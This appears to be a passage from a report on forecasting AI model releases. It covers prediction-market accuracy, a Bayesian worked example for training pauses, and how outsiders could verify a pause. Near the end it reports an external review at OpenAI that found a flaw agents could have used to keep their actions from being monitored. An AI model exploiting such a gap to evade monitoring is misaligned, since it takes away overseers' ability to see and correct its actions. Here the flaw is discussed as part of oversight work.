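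The table shows scores for the Astra and GPT-6 prices, using the midpoint where a source gives a range. The Manifold price comes from *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st*, and the September prices for later versions of Astra come from Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026). Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* records another Polymarket price.

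| Market and date of price | Question | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, early May | GPT-6 before 1 June | 9% | No | 0.008 |
| Polymarket, 14 August | Astra by 31 August | 13% | No | 0.017 |
| Polymarket, 14 August | Astra by 15 September | 40% | Yes | 0.360 |
| Polymarket, 14 August | Astra by 30 September | 78% | Yes | 0.048 |
| Polymarket, 14 August | Astra by 31 October | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |
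| Polymarket via Orrery, 15 August | GPT-6 by 15 September | 21% | Yes | 0.624 |
| Polymarket via yam News, by 19 August | Astra by 15 September | 59% | Yes | 0.168 |
| Polymarket via yam News, by 19 August | Astra by 30 September | 72% | Yes | 0.078 |
| Kalshi via Hari, 2 September | Astra before 1 October | 98.5% | Yes | 0.0002 |
| Kalshi via Hari, 2 September | "GPT-6 or greater" before 1 October | 88% | Yes | 0.014 |
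| Polymarket, about 4 September | Astra 6.1 or later by 31 October | 29% | No | 0.084 |
| Polymarket, about 4 September | Astra 6.1 or later by 31 December | 74% | Yes | 0.068 |

These outcomes are based on the assumption that the general public could use Astra by 15 September. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access on 3 September and promised it to paying users "over the coming days".

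The average score is 0.12, about half what a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. But nine of the 12 scores depend on the date of one release. If Astra had come out on 16 September instead, the same market prices would have averaged 0.07, a considerably better score.

Several of the prices also reflect very little trading. By 15 August, people had bet $10.64 on whether GPT-6 would be released by 15 September, and the best offers to buy and sell were 20 cents apart. The market on later versions of Astra had attracted one dollar. Its price implied a 29% chance of a release by the end of October, which looks perceptive given OpenAI's own plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but one dollar of trading is hardly evidence that traders collectively forecast well.

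The wording of a question can matter as much as the date. In mid-August, the chance of a "GPT-6" release by 15 September was about half that of an "Astra" release, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew that Astra would be called GPT-6. Hari attributes the 10- or 11-cent gap on Kalshi in September to the same uncertainty. A trader could forecast OpenAI's schedule correctly and still lose money because of the name.

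Limited releases cause similar problems. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes the first version of GPT-5.6 as a preview for users selected by the US government. Whether that counts as a release depends on the market's rules.

Traders had a dispute of this kind over Claude Mythos. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* ("Polymarket angered those who bet on the arrival of Claude Mythos") reports that Polymarket opened a market on the model's release the day after the March leak, and that bets reached nearly $3 million. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Polymarket added a condition that any model officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Traders who had bet on a different date objected that Fable was much more limited than the leaked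 model. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, later listed a Mythos release by 9 June at 100%, but because that price came after the release, it doesn't show whether traders had predicted it.

Some successful bets on release dates may have relied on inside information. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. If the traders had inside information, their bets made the market price a better signal for everyone else, but a worse measure of how well outsiders can predict releases from public evidence.

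Forecasts made long before a release have been less accurate. In November 2025, the median forecast for GPT-6, based on only 16 forecasters, was 9 March 2027, according to a related question listed on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six months before that date and 23 days before the start of the forecast range. Metaculus normally shows the middle half of the distribution, so a release should come before the range a quarter of the time.

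Metaculus forecasters did better on GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The 1,229 people who answered Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) had a final median of 14 August, a week after the release. The final median of the 113 who answered Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) was five days after it. However, forecasters could keep revising their answers as the launch approached. Crowds seem able to predict a release date to within a few weeks once it is near, but there is little evidence that they can do so much earlier. All these questions concern releases, so they do not test whether crowds can predict a pause or its length.

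### A worked forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much an announced pause should change a release forecast. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The rule multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event will happen) / P(evidence if it will not)

Suppose an outsider believes there is a 70% chance that a developer will release its next main model within 60 days. The developer then announces a training pause without saying which model it affects. The outsider assumes a 20% chance of such an announcement if the release is coming within 60 days and a 35% chance if it is not. The old odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, and the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. Multiplying them gives new odds of 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

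The developer later states whether the pause covers the next model or only the models after it. The table shows the result in each case. All the numbers except the updated probabilities are illustrative assumptions.

| New information | Chance of it if the model ships within 60 days | Chance of it if the model does not | Updated probability of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of unknown scope | 20% | 35% | 57% |
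| Then: only later models affected | 50% | 30% | 69% |
| Or then: next model affected | 50% | 70% | 49% |

A forecaster who changes a predicted release date after hearing of a pause would reverse almost all of that change on learning that the pause affects only later models. Which models are affected therefore matters more to the forecast than the fact that there is a pause, and it is often the last detail outsiders learn.

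The schedule offers a rough check on these numbers. If the release was equally likely on each of the 60 days, a 14-day delay from a pause pushes it out of the period only if it was due in the last 14 days. That lowers the probability from 70% to about 54%. The table's figure of 49% is slightly lower, which is reasonable if a pause also makes a release hold more likely.

The most doubtful assumption is that developers announce pauses less often when a release is near. The opposite may be true, because a powerful new model nearing release might prompt a pause. If the first two likelihoods were reversed, so that the chance of an announcement was 35% when a model was about to ship and 20% when it was not, the announcement would raise the probability of release from 70% to 80%.

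OpenAI's two cases in 2026 offer some support for this view. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after its August announcement and GPT-6.2 Astra 53 days after its September one, so a forecast of a new Astra model within 60 days would have been right both times. But OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in between, so a forecast that it would release that specific model would have been wrong. Two cases are far too few to estimate the likelihoods, so a cautious forecaster should adjust only slightly until the developer discloses the scope.

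### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

All these forecasts depend on developers telling the truth about their training. Anthropic, for example, is the only source for both the original and new dates of its pretraining run, so Tech Trenches objects that "there is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit".

The objection applies most strongly to a run that has not started. Interrupting a run leaves evidence, such as job logs, dated checkpoints and chips moved to other work, even if outsiders cannot see it. Postponing a run may leave only a revised plan. To prove that the delay was real, the developer would have to show that it could and would have started on the original date.

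Legal liability for false statements in a prospectus gives some reason to trust what a company says there about a pause. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, US securities law also forbids it from misleading investors about important matters elsewhere, including in Amodei's essay. But in the filing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic said only that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A statement that vague could be true even if the delay barely affected the company. Liability discourages a company from inventing a pause but does little to make it disclose every real one promptly.

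Outside evaluators working within a company could check much more. With access to internal schedules and job logs, they could confirm when a run stopped and restarted. METR's stay at Anthropic included the day the company disclosed the pretraining delay and probably part of its summer pause. But METR was there to study the speed of research, so its report is not an audit of either decision. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public also had to trust METR's judgement.

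METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Reuters. Outsiders would probably not have found it on their own. Yet the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. An evaluator can confirm that the conditions for a restart have been met only if the company asks it to check them and gives it enough time.

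Even an evaluator with full access needs a reliable record of the original plan. A developer could give the evaluator its training schedule before any pause, so that it could not later invent an earlier start date. The developer could still schedule an unrealistically early start and then take credit for the delay, so the evaluator would need to check whether the data, staff and chips were ready by that date.

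Under proposals to verify compute use, chips or data centres would generally keep records of their work. An inspector could compare these records with the developer's account and so rely less on the developer's word. This would suit pretraining better than RL, because a large pretraining run occupies thousands of closely connected chips for a long time. RL rollouts are harder to identify because a chip does much the same arithmetic to produce a rollout as to answer a customer. An inspector who looked only at power use or chip activity could mistake customer traffic for a forbidden RL run, or the reverse.

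To verify an RL pause, an inspector would also need to know whether the developer was using the model's outputs to update its weights. Records from OpenAI's Control Room could help by showing when a particular job stopped, provided that someone independent confirmed that the records were complete and that no training took place outside the system.
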